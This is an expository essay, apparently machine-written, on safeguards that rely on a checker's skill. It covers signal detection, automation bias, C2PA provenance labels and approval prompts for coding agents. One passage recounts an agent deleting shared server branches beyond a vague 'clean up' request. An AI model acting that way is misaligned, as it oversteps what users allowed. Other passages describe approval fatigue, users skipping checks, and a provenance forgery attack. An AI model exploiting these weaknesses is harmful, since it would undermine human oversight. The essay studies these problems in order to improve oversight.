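# Safeguards that depend on the skill of the person checking: evidence and design

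## How protection can depend on the checker

Many safeguards on AI systems leave the last step to the judgement of a checker, who might read an AI's answer before relying on it, approve a command before it runs, or look up where a picture came from. The checker can be a person or, increasingly, a second AI model. The protection can vary greatly from one checker to the next.

The same browser warning can protect a security specialist but not a novice. Suppose someone tries to open their bank's website, and the browser warns that it cannot verify the site's certificate, the digital document that proves who runs the site. A specialist understands that the page may belong to an impostor and leaves. A novice may reason that banks have excellent security, so the warning must be a technicality, and continue to the login page.

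In AI, the things to check are mostly the output of language models, which are programs trained on large quantities of text to produce text. A language model becomes an agent when software lets it choose and carry out its own actions, such as searching files or running commands. Developers also train language models on ratings. People or other models score a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. Raters are therefore checkers too, and their mistakes affect how the model later behaves.

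### Four steps of a check

A check has to get through four steps. The checker notices that there is something to check, understands it, tells right from wrong, and acts on the result. The chance of getting through all four is a product:

P(protected) = P(notices) × P(understands | notices) × P(judges rightly | notices and understands) × P(acts | all of the above)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor counts only the cases that passed the earlier steps, which matters when estimating the factors from data. If half of all users notice a warning and the same half understand it, then half of all users get past both steps, not the quarter that multiplying the two overall rates would give.

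The figures below are invented, to show how the multiplication works.

| Step | Expert | Novice | Novice's total if this step never failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notices | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Understands | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Tells right from wrong | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Acts | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| All four | 0.66 | 0.10 | |

The expert is good at every step and still fails about one time in three. The novice fails nine times in ten. Perfecting the novice's judgement would help more here than perfecting any other single step, but the novice would still be unprotected three times out of four.

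Real data rarely fit the formula neatly. *Influences of Human Demographics, Brand Familiarity and Security Backgrounds on Homograph Recognition* (2019) cites a study of the permission screens on Android phones. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions while installing an app, and only 3% of people in an internet survey answered every comprehension question correctly. These two figures should not be multiplied, because the 3% is not a share of those who had paid attention.

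People can also be protected without completing every step. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard five-stage model of warnings: notice, comprehend, believe, feel motivated, behave. (In the four steps above, belief belongs to judging and motivation to acting.) In the first experiment, 40 people looked up facts on Google. Half were shown small labels beside suspect search results, which they routinely overlooked. The other half were shown full-page warnings, which they noticed and often responded to by looking for another source. A second experiment, with 238 crowdworkers and eight full-page designs, confirmed the effect on behaviour, but neither comprehension nor fear of harm changed its size. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that the interruption itself caused much of the effect. If so, the product of the four steps understates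 the protection, but the same interruption would presumably also drive people away from a good page flagged by mistake.

### Skill curves and floors

A safeguard's skill curve plots the share of harmful errors it stops against the skill of the checker. Skill means skill at this particular check. Researchers have to measure it separately from the errors caught, for example with a test beforehand, because if "skilled" meant "caught the errors", every curve would slope upwards by definition.

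When protection is plotted against the checker's skill, a steep curve might run from 5% for a novice to 90% for a specialist. A flat, low curve might stay near 20% for everyone, perhaps because the evidence a checker would need is missing. A flat, high curve might run from 85% to 95% because the system blocks most of the harm before anyone has to make a decision.

The floor is the protection that remains when the checker has no relevant skill or does nothing. Protection can differ between these two cases. A block that stays in place until someone removes it protects a person who walks away from the computer, but not one who confidently clicks the wrong button. Graceful degradation means that protection falls slowly as skill falls and stops at a useful floor. The flat and high curve has this property, but the flat and low curve doesn't because its floor is too low to be useful.

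An average over all users can hide these differences. Suppose one safeguard stops 60% of harmful errors for every user, while another stops 90% for two thirds of users and none for the remaining third. Both average 60%, so they would look equal in a report that gives only the average. But the second leaves a third of its users unprotected, and if fraudsters can work out who those users are, the harm will be greater than expected from the average.

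### Signal detection: skill and suspicion

A safeguard that blocks everything lets no errors through, however unskilled the checker. A curve showing how protection varies with the checker's skill therefore means little without the rate at which the checker rejects acceptable items.

Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, keeps the two apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. In the terms used here, a hit is the rejection of something wrong, and a false alarm is the rejection of something that was fine. Letting something wrong through is a false acceptance. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the checker tells the two kinds of item apart:

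d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28.

Suppose two checkers each see 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and each rejects 10 of the right ones. The first catches 90 of the wrong answers, which gives a d′ of z(0.9) − z(0.1) = 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. The second catches 30, which gives a d′ of z(0.3) − z(0.1) = −0.52 − (−1.28), or about 0.76. Their false alarm rates are the same, so the difference in d′ comes entirely from how many wrong answers they catch.

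A third checker rejects everything. This checker catches all 100 wrong answers, more than the expert does, but also rejects all 100 right ones. The verdict is the same for every answer, so it carries no information. The formula can't be applied directly to these rates because z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual correction, which is to add one half to each count and one to each total. Both rates become 100.5/101, and d′ is exactly zero. Someone who rejects at random seven times in ten also scores zero.

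A separate measure, the criterion c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], describes a checker's willingness to reject. A negative c means the checker rejects readily. How readily a checker should reject depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If one answer in twenty is wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* implies that a checker should reject only when the evidence is at least nineteen times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. If a false acceptance is instead nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the evidence need only be equally likely in both cases.

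Real checkers can reject nearly everything. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations, half of which broke exactly one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with a written account of the steps an assistant had supposedly taken to verify them. Hit rates stayed at 99% or above throughout. But when the reviews had no label showing which restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. For the worst-affected model, Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b, they rose from 58% to 96% with the most elaborate version. Labelling the reviews reduced that to 65%.

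Chen and colleagues conclude that the checkers had become more suspicious but no less able. They infer that low sensitivity calls for a more capable checker, while a shifted criterion calls for recalibrating the existing one. The pooled figures support their conclusion, with d′ between 2.25 and 2.68 at every level of detail. The conclusion is harder to support for qwen3-next-80b, whose published rates imply that d′ fell from about 2.2 to about 0.7, although with a hit rate at the ceiling that estimate depends heavily on the correction. However, 98% of the hits across all models named the requirement that was actually broken, so a person who read the reasons would learn more than one who saw only the verdicts. The review that exposed the error was always on the screen, so the results don't show how these models would cope if it were hidden.

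AI advice can also change how much evidence people require. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ between versions of the task, but people accepted a theme on less evidence when the AI gave a recommendation, and the effect was largest when it also gave an explanation. A version that let people explore the evidence without a recommendation produced no significant shift. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge made no difference to how much evidence they required. Benk and Miller infer that experts are as susceptible to this shift as novices, which is plausible, but their participants were lay people solving word puzzles.

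### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking enough at the evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, from commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites experiments in which some people made commission errors even after viewing all the information that contradicted the advice.

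The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable than the person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after dismissing their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian airliner.

A study by Kahn and colleagues bears on whether skill protects against automation bias. It compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft, received advice, and could then change their answer. The cadets changed it in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).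 The cadets seem to have trusted advice in proportion to its merits, but this cannot be attributed to their training in AI, because they were also much better at identifying aircraft (77% correct in the practice rounds, against 52%) and took the survey three years later than the public. Earlier work by two of the same researchers found a Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people with a little knowledge of AI are the most overconfident. Protection may therefore fall as people gain a little skill, and rise only as they gain more.

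Reviews of the wider literature reach different conclusions. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that both experts and novices monitor reliable machines too little. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used specialists on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did used paid crowdworkers with no stake in the outcome. Because expertise and motivation rise together in this comparison, it cannot show which of them protected against the bias.

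The concept also applies to AI checkers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that audit software rely too much on an automatic scanner's assurances. It also tries remedies first developed for people, such as making the checker commit to an answer before seeing the scanner's.

### When skill is not what is missing

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for human oversight that helps to locate a failure. It proposes that catching an AI's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. In practice, this means asking whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer can notice it and interpret it correctly, and whether the overseer can act and the action is feasible in the circumstances. Gaube and colleagues tried out the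 framework by filling in a template for four fields, including hiring and air traffic control, but it has not been shown to reduce errors. Their notion of an overseer's capability to intervene also combines expertise with authority and willingness. These are better kept separate, because a training course supplies only expertise.

Skilled people also have lapses of attention. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes brain-imaging research in which people's response to a security warning weakened by the second viewing and kept falling with each repetition. The response recovered after a break, and varying the warning's appearance countered the decline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026),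 software practitioners said that how closely they watch an agent varies with perceived risk, trust, time and fatigue. A high approval rate among users of coding agents is therefore weak evidence about their competence. The remedies for these problems are fewer interruptions and easier corrections.

The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a review in which mental load made automation bias worse, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, finds that the evidence on time pressure itself is inconsistent. More time per case may help much more in some tasks than in others, so its effect is worth testing before anyone pays for it.

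Even a skilled checker needs enough information to test a result. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the execution records or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) needed to reproduce a run. For the rest, even an expert reviewer who read the code could not repeat the result unless the system's publisher supplied what was missing.

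One way to separate these causes is to give the same checker the same items with ample time, complete information and a warning that some are wrong. The errors the checker still misses are a fair measure of how much skill they lack.

Authority has to be tested separately from judgment, because a checker can judge perfectly and still lack the authority to act. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements for an overseer, drawn from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: knowledge of the system, the power to change what it does, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. A reviewer who spots a dangerous output but cannot stop it meets three of these requirements but protects nobody. Laws that require competent overseers cover only part of this list. Overseers also need the right to halt the system and a manager who will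 not punish them for doing so.

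## Looking up where an image came from

Whether people can check a photograph online depends mostly on whether they notice that evidence about it exists, understand that evidence and use it to judge the picture. Authority to act on that judgement is seldom the obstacle, because nobody needs permission to disbelieve a photograph. Some of the evidence now comes as Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's history that travels with the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded, maintains the open standard behind the record.

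### How the record works

A camera, editing program or AI image generator that supports the standard writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file. These can cover the device, the date and place, each edit, and any other pictures used to make the image. The manifest also contains a hash, a short string computed from the file that comes out differently if the file changes. The tool then signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key, and a certificate links that key to a named signer. When someone edits the picture in another supporting program, that program can add its own signed manifest.

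The signer is often a device or a piece of software, and the standard does not require anyone to name the photographer. A manifest can also include details that no device recorded, such as a location someone typed in. In its guidance, C2PA asks app designers to distinguish these from recorded details with wording such as "Recorded by the capture device" and "Entered by the creator".

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how software validates a record. The software looks for a signed manifest in the file, checks that the signature comes from a valid certificate on a list of trusted signers, then recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. Validation can fail without fraud. For example, someone may have brightened the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, which breaks the match. C2PA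 expects this to happen often until more programs adopt the standard. If the signature is valid but the signer isn't on the app's list, the guidance suggests a warning that the app can't verify the signer's identity.

The guidance recommends four levels of disclosure.

| Level | What the viewer sees | Typical reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An icon or short label showing that a record exists, with a warning if validation failed | Anyone scrolling past |
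| 2 | A summary: the signer, a trusted timestamp if there is one, and how the picture originated | An ordinary viewer who taps the icon |
| 3 | The full history of edits, source pictures and credits | A viewer who wants detail |
| 4 | All the technical data, usually in a separate tool | Journalists, forensic experts, lawyers |

A screenshot doesn't include the image's provenance record, and uploading the image to a platform that doesn't support these records can remove it. If the record was stored only in the file, it is then permanently lost. If the signer also stored a copy online, software can sometimes find it. An invisible watermark in the image can contain an identifier that points to the stored copy. Otherwise, the software can compute a fingerprint, a kind of hash designed to survive small changes to the image, and search a database for a match.

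Even a perfect record does not show that a social media post is true. The caption sits outside the signed file, so a genuine photograph with a false caption passes every test. Signers can also make false statements, because the signature shows only who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. This is why Young and colleagues stress that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

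### One user's lookup

Suppose a woman sees a photograph of a flooded railway station with the caption "Central station this morning". The photograph is real, but someone took it two years ago in another city, and whoever posted it cropped out the station's sign. The camera and the editing program both support Content Credentials, and the platform has kept the record, so she could find the evidence against the caption in a tap or two.

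The user first has to notice the icon and know that it opens something. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025) ran focus groups with 18 people in the EU and the US. Most said that AI labels had played no significant role in their time online, and some had never heard of them. A user who notices the icon but takes it for a seal of approval may be worse off than one who misses it, because the icon looks the same whether the caption is true or false.

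She taps it and reads that the picture was "Signed by" an editing program. To use that, she has to know that the software company is vouching only for the steps its program recorded, not for anything about the flood. The edit history lists a crop. Cropping is routine, and she can't tell from the entry alone whether the missing strip mattered. C2PA suggests highlighting the region of a picture that an edit affected, which would help her only if the app also displayed the original. The most useful entry is the date. She needs no technical knowledge to compare it with the words "this morning" and see that the caption is wrong, but the software won't make the comparison for her.

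If the platform had stripped the record, she would have had to interpret its absence. How much a missing record means depends on how many genuine photographs have one. Suppose that 5% of genuine news photographs reach viewers with a camera's signature and that no fakes do (both figures are invented). A missing signature is then only 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely for a fake as for a genuine picture, which is practically no evidence. If 90% of genuine photographs arrived with a signature, the ratio would be 1/0.10, or 10, and suspicion would be reasonable. The right response to a missing signature therefore changes as adoption grows, and few users will know the current rate. Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of unsigned content over time, and worry about what this would do to footage of atrocities filmed by witnesses who have no signing tools.

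### More trust or better judgement

A useful origin record should make people believe true posts more and false posts less. An experiment that measures only trust can't detect this.

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) was the earliest large test to cover both deceptive and honest media. In it, 595 people in the US and UK rated images and videos in a mock Twitter-like feed, then rated them again after the researchers had added origin records. The records often lowered trust in deceptive media, especially where they showed that an image combined several pictures. They also made some judgements of honest media less accurate. Incomplete or invalid records reduced belief in the content itself, even though a gap in a file's history is weak evidence of whether the claim is true. Changing the wording and design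 of the indicators made no significant difference.

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, ICWSM 2026) reports a far larger experiment, which got a more positive result by testing a narrower question. It recruited 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway. Each saw six previews of news articles, three from a highly trusted outlet in their country and three from a less trusted one. The images had either nothing beneath them, the Content Credentials logo alone, a summary of the source, or a full record with verification details and edits. On a seven-point scale, trust in the outlet averaged 3.91 with no label. It rose by 0.13 points with the logo, 0.29 with the summary and 0.50 with the full record. Ratings of how clear the image's origins were rose much more, by 2.01 points with the full record. Age, gender and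 political orientation made no detectable difference to the gain in trust.

Participants had no fakes to catch, because the researchers deliberately left out AI-generated images and used only stock or editorial photographs. They also filled gaps in the records with their own text and used standard placeholder text for the edits. This was a sensible way to keep the versions comparable, but it means that trust rose in response to records that were partly made up. Trust rose slightly more for the less trusted outlets. According to the researchers' linear model, a full record narrowed the trust gap between the two kinds of outlet by about 0.16 points, from a little over one point. If the public's prior distrust was deserved, the records made people's judgments of the outlets slightly worse.

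The two experiments' findings are compatible. Feng and colleagues included deceptive pictures whose records exposed them, and trust in those fell, while trust rose in Trattner and colleagues' experiment, which showed only real photographs with reassuring records. Together, the findings suggest that people respond to what a record contains but also let it influence their judgement of things it doesn't cover.

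A smaller study, *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System* (Forstner, Lysova and colleagues, 2025), shows the second tendency clearly. The researchers had 202 people in the UK and US choose articles from a mock news site. One group saw no labels, another saw a C2PA label, and two saw an Image Trust Score, a letter grade modelled on European food labels, in either colour or black and white. All the labels raised trust in the chosen article, but none significantly changed trust in the image, which was the only thing they described. When asked what the label meant, 44% of participants chose "How trustworthy the article is". That probably understates the confusion, because the researchers also accepted "How trustworthy the image is" as correct, although an origin record cannot show that.

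Participants found the letter grade easier to understand than the C2PA label and more useful for choosing articles. However, every grade they saw was an A, so the study doesn't show whether they would have avoided an image graded E. Only 2% to 6% of participants clicked for an explanation, depending on the label. The full articles already displayed a more detailed label without a click, so this isn't a direct estimate of how many people would open a record in a feed, but it gives little reason to expect that many would.

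The clearest test of discrimination concerns labels that mark pictures as AI-generated. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people 24 social media posts and asked them whether each post's claim was true. There were six posts for each combination of true or false claim and human-made or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, and a second saw correct labels on every AI image. Another group saw one in three posts mislabelled, with some AI images unlabelled and some human-made images labelled as AI-generated.

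Labels helped people recognize false posts with AI images, as intended, raising the share they disbelieved from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people also became less likely to believe true posts with AI images, and more likely to believe false posts with human-made images, such as old photographs presented as new. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true from false, with d′ falling from 0.47 to 0.41. This decline is only just statistically significant, so I would not put much weight on its exact size, but an improvement worth having should have been visible in a sample this large.

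One explanation is the implied truth effect: once some posts have a label, people take its absence as a sign that a picture can be trusted. C2PA warns designers about this too. But the effect should also have raised belief in true posts with human-made images, and that belief did not rise. Another explanation, from Höltervennhoff and colleagues, is distraction, since people looking out for AI may forget the older tricks. Under either explanation, labels make people easier to mislead with unlabelled images. Participants who saw wrong labels still relied on them, and caught fewer of the false posts with AI images than people who saw accurate labels. Half the posts in the experiment were false and the names of those who posted them were hidden, so effects in a real feed may differ. Still, 76% of those who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms.

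### What fact-checkers do differently

In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers took a quick look, then opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind the site. This method, called lateral reading, led them to better-founded conclusions in a fraction of the time. The groups were small, but the historians evaluate sources for a living, and their skill with documents did not carry over to the web.

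To check the picture of the flooded station, a lateral reader would look for local news of a flood and run a reverse image search, which can turn up earlier copies. Both steps work even if the picture never had a signed record or a platform has stripped it. By contrast, the deeper levels of Content Credentials give more and more detail about the file itself, which suits the historians' habit better than the fact-checkers'. The signer's name is the most useful entry for a lateral reader, who can search for it.

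Short lessons can teach some of this. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and colleagues tested six 50-minute lessons in high school government classes across an urban district. Among 499 students, those who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than those who had their usual classes. This is encouraging evidence that students can apply the lessons on a test. Applying them in daily life is harder, because students browsing a feed are not told to evaluate what they see, as they are on a test.

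### Asking less of the user

Platforms can read the record themselves and show a label by default. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues reviewed their policies in March 2025, coverage was uneven. Facebook and Instagram added an "AI Info" label if a file's metadata revealed AI generation, and TikTok added an "AI-generated" label. LinkedIn displayed Content Credentials. YouTube relied on uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic content, but could also mark a video "Captured with a camera" if its record confirmed that. X had no uniform label. In January 2026, Young and colleagues found that platforms still displayed origin information in very different ways.

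A default label means the user doesn't have to notice and open the record, but it reduces a whole history to a word or two. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first used the label "Made with AI" and changed it to "AI Info" after people complained that their pictures had been wrongly flagged. The new label is harder to dispute but less informative. Neither label would help with the picture of the flooded station, since no AI was involved. Showing the date and place beside the caption would help more, although the user would still have to notice that they contradict it.

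Detection tools built into common apps could also do some of the checking for users. At present, an AI company's tool typically detects only whether that company's own system made or altered a picture. A user who doesn't know where the picture came from may have to try several tools, and even if every result is negative, the picture could have come from a generator that has no tool. If an app ran all the available checks in the background, the user wouldn't need to know which tools to try. The main drawback is security, because anyone who can query a watermark detector freely can keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues therefore want extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before companies open their detectors to the public.

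Their own proposal, high-confidence authentication, would show the public only results that software can establish cryptographically. They considered pictures that had a signed manifest, an invisible watermark and a stored fingerprint, and worked through 60 combinations of results that the three checks could return after various edits and attacks. Only 20 justified high confidence. In each of these, either the manifest was present and passed validation, or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the picture. Weaker signals, such as a fingerprint match, would go to forensic investigators, who can weigh them against other evidence.

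This division of labour makes sense for unskilled users, who would see fewer misleading results, but they would get no result for most pictures. Even a picture with a working watermark would return nothing if a platform had resized it, because the hash would no longer match. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms sign a new manifest when they transform a file, which would help if platforms did it. Until they do, users have to interpret a missing result, which is one of the harder parts of the lookup.

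Two attacks in the report show that viewers still need judgement when a lookup returns a result. In one, an attacker uses an AI tool to change a trivial patch of a genuine photograph. The tool truthfully records the use of AI, and a crude label then makes the whole picture look fake. The proposed remedy is to display the original and highlight the patch, so that viewers can decide whether the edit matters. This is probably easier than reading a manifest, but viewers must still use their judgement. In the other attack, someone strips the record from an AI-generated image and signs it again with a stolen certificate, adding a claim that a camera took it. The image can pass validation until someone reports the theft and the list of trusted signers is updated. Even a skilled viewer could not detect this fake by reading the record, though lateral reading might expose it. The report leaves user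 studies for later work, so the benefit to ordinary viewers is still a prediction.

### What the law requires

In the EU, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules*, 2026). Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form. Generators on the market before that date had a grace period that ended on 2 December 2026, according to compliancehub.wiki and Usercentrics, a compliance vendor. Deepfakes also need a clear, visible label. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps for meeting these duties.

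California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and the state rewrote it within weeks through SB 1000, which came into force on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that providers must now offer a free "disclosure verification tool" in place of the earlier "AI detection tool". The new tool must accept an uploaded file or a web address, and support technology that lets people use it without visiting the provider's website, which could allow checks inside other apps. It only has to cover content from the provider's own system. Providers must still embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but they no longer have to offer users a visible one, so for now Californians who want to know whether a picture is synthetic depend more on a lookup than the original law intended.

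Platforms are due to take over some of that work. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect origin data that meets recognised standards, tell users when it reliably indicates that AI generated the content or a camera captured it, and let them inspect it. They must also preserve the data where technically feasible. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the measures signed on 30 September. From 2028, new cameras and other recording devices sold in the state must embed hidden disclosures by default, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

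Platforms following the rules could still show unreliable information to users who can't recognise it. Before the rewrite, Young and colleagues warned that California's definition of acceptable origin data, which refers to "widely adopted specifications", might include older photo metadata that anyone can edit. An attacker could then change the date on a photograph, and the platform would display the false date. SB 1000 keeps very similar wording. A platform can avoid the problem by showing signed and unsigned data differently, but a small difference would help only the users who know what it means.

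## Approving the commands of a coding agent

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Before certain actions, it stops and waits for the user to approve or refuse, so the user doesn't have to look for something to check, as they would with a photograph. Users can hardly miss this permission prompt, but they can easily approve it without reading it. Even those who read it carefully may not find enough information to decide.

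### What a prompt leaves out

Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). To judge the command, the user needs to know what it will change, who else relies on those things, whether anyone can undo the change, and whether it falls within the original request. The line may show none of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine. Approving it runs whatever code the file contains, and the prompt doesn't display that code.

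Vague requests make it harder to decide whether to approve a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of its agents' mistakes. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate version of a project's code, and programmers often keep one copy on their own computer and another on a server they share with colleagues. The user may have meant only the local copies. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

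In Git, the most widely used version-control program, such a command might read `git push origin --delete login-fix search-v2`. A novice sees the word "delete", which matches the request, and two names that mean little to them. An experienced user knows that "push origin" sends the deletion to the shared server, but even they can't tell from the prompt whether a colleague is still working on `search-v2` or has another copy. They would have to look at the branch's recent history, or ask.

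Sometimes a command is dangerous only because of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and several steps later requests permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct, and the file name doesn't reveal that the file contains raw rows.

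The researchers tested whether a fuller prompt helps by having 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action, and 43.3% when it gave the exact details. They approved 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps, and 24.2% when it connected those facts in a statement of what the action would do. That last improvement could be due to chance, so most of the gain came from the extra information.

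People who saw the fullest prompt also refused harmless requests more often, 14.2% of the time compared with 8.3%. However, the pooled rates imply that they were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not merely more suspicious, with a d′ of about 1.77 instead of 1.26. Their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, so a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes.

### One dangerous command per session

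Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment comparing people who answer these prompts with a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to block a command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text was changed, so approving it did no harm.

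The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
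| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone, which stopped 89.0%, but 76 points more than the person alone.

People also caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If the two had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some commands were probably hard for both to catch. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with a classifier in place. They might relax because they expected it to catch everything, or pay more attention because they saw fewer prompts.

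People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention after many routine requests, could explain this drop. But each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't fully explain the misses, because about five in six of the testers who saw the command early still missed it.

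Anthropic doesn't break the result down by expertise, so the experiment can't show whether a specialist would have done much better than a novice. Testers who approved the command may not have read it, may not have understood it, or may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. None of them was working on their own code. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report false alarms (harmless commands blocked) for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, so readers can't calculate d′ for either. A moderate bias would not reverse the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the human figure could be quite different for developers protecting their own work.

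A study of people outside the software industry found a much higher rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Only 12% refused an unnecessary call to the airport, but 79% refused a public post saying the user was travelling. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal. Any of these could explain the higher rate. Still, people with no professional software background can reject many unwanted actions if they can see what the actions would do.

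### Rejecting plans but approving commands

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex.

A plan is also easier for most users to judge because it describes the intended work in ordinary language and arrives before the agent has done much. In an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. But users may reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. And a sensible plan to tidy up branches can still lead to a command that deletes the wrong ones.

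Many users reduce the interruptions themselves. Anthropic found that 62% had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. Carelessly choosing "always" is riskier than carelessly approving one command, because it also approves later commands that the user will never see.

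Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve this. Another group in Yan's experiment could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. They then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions that came up. Overall, they blocked fewer excessive actions than the people who had to approve or reject every action.

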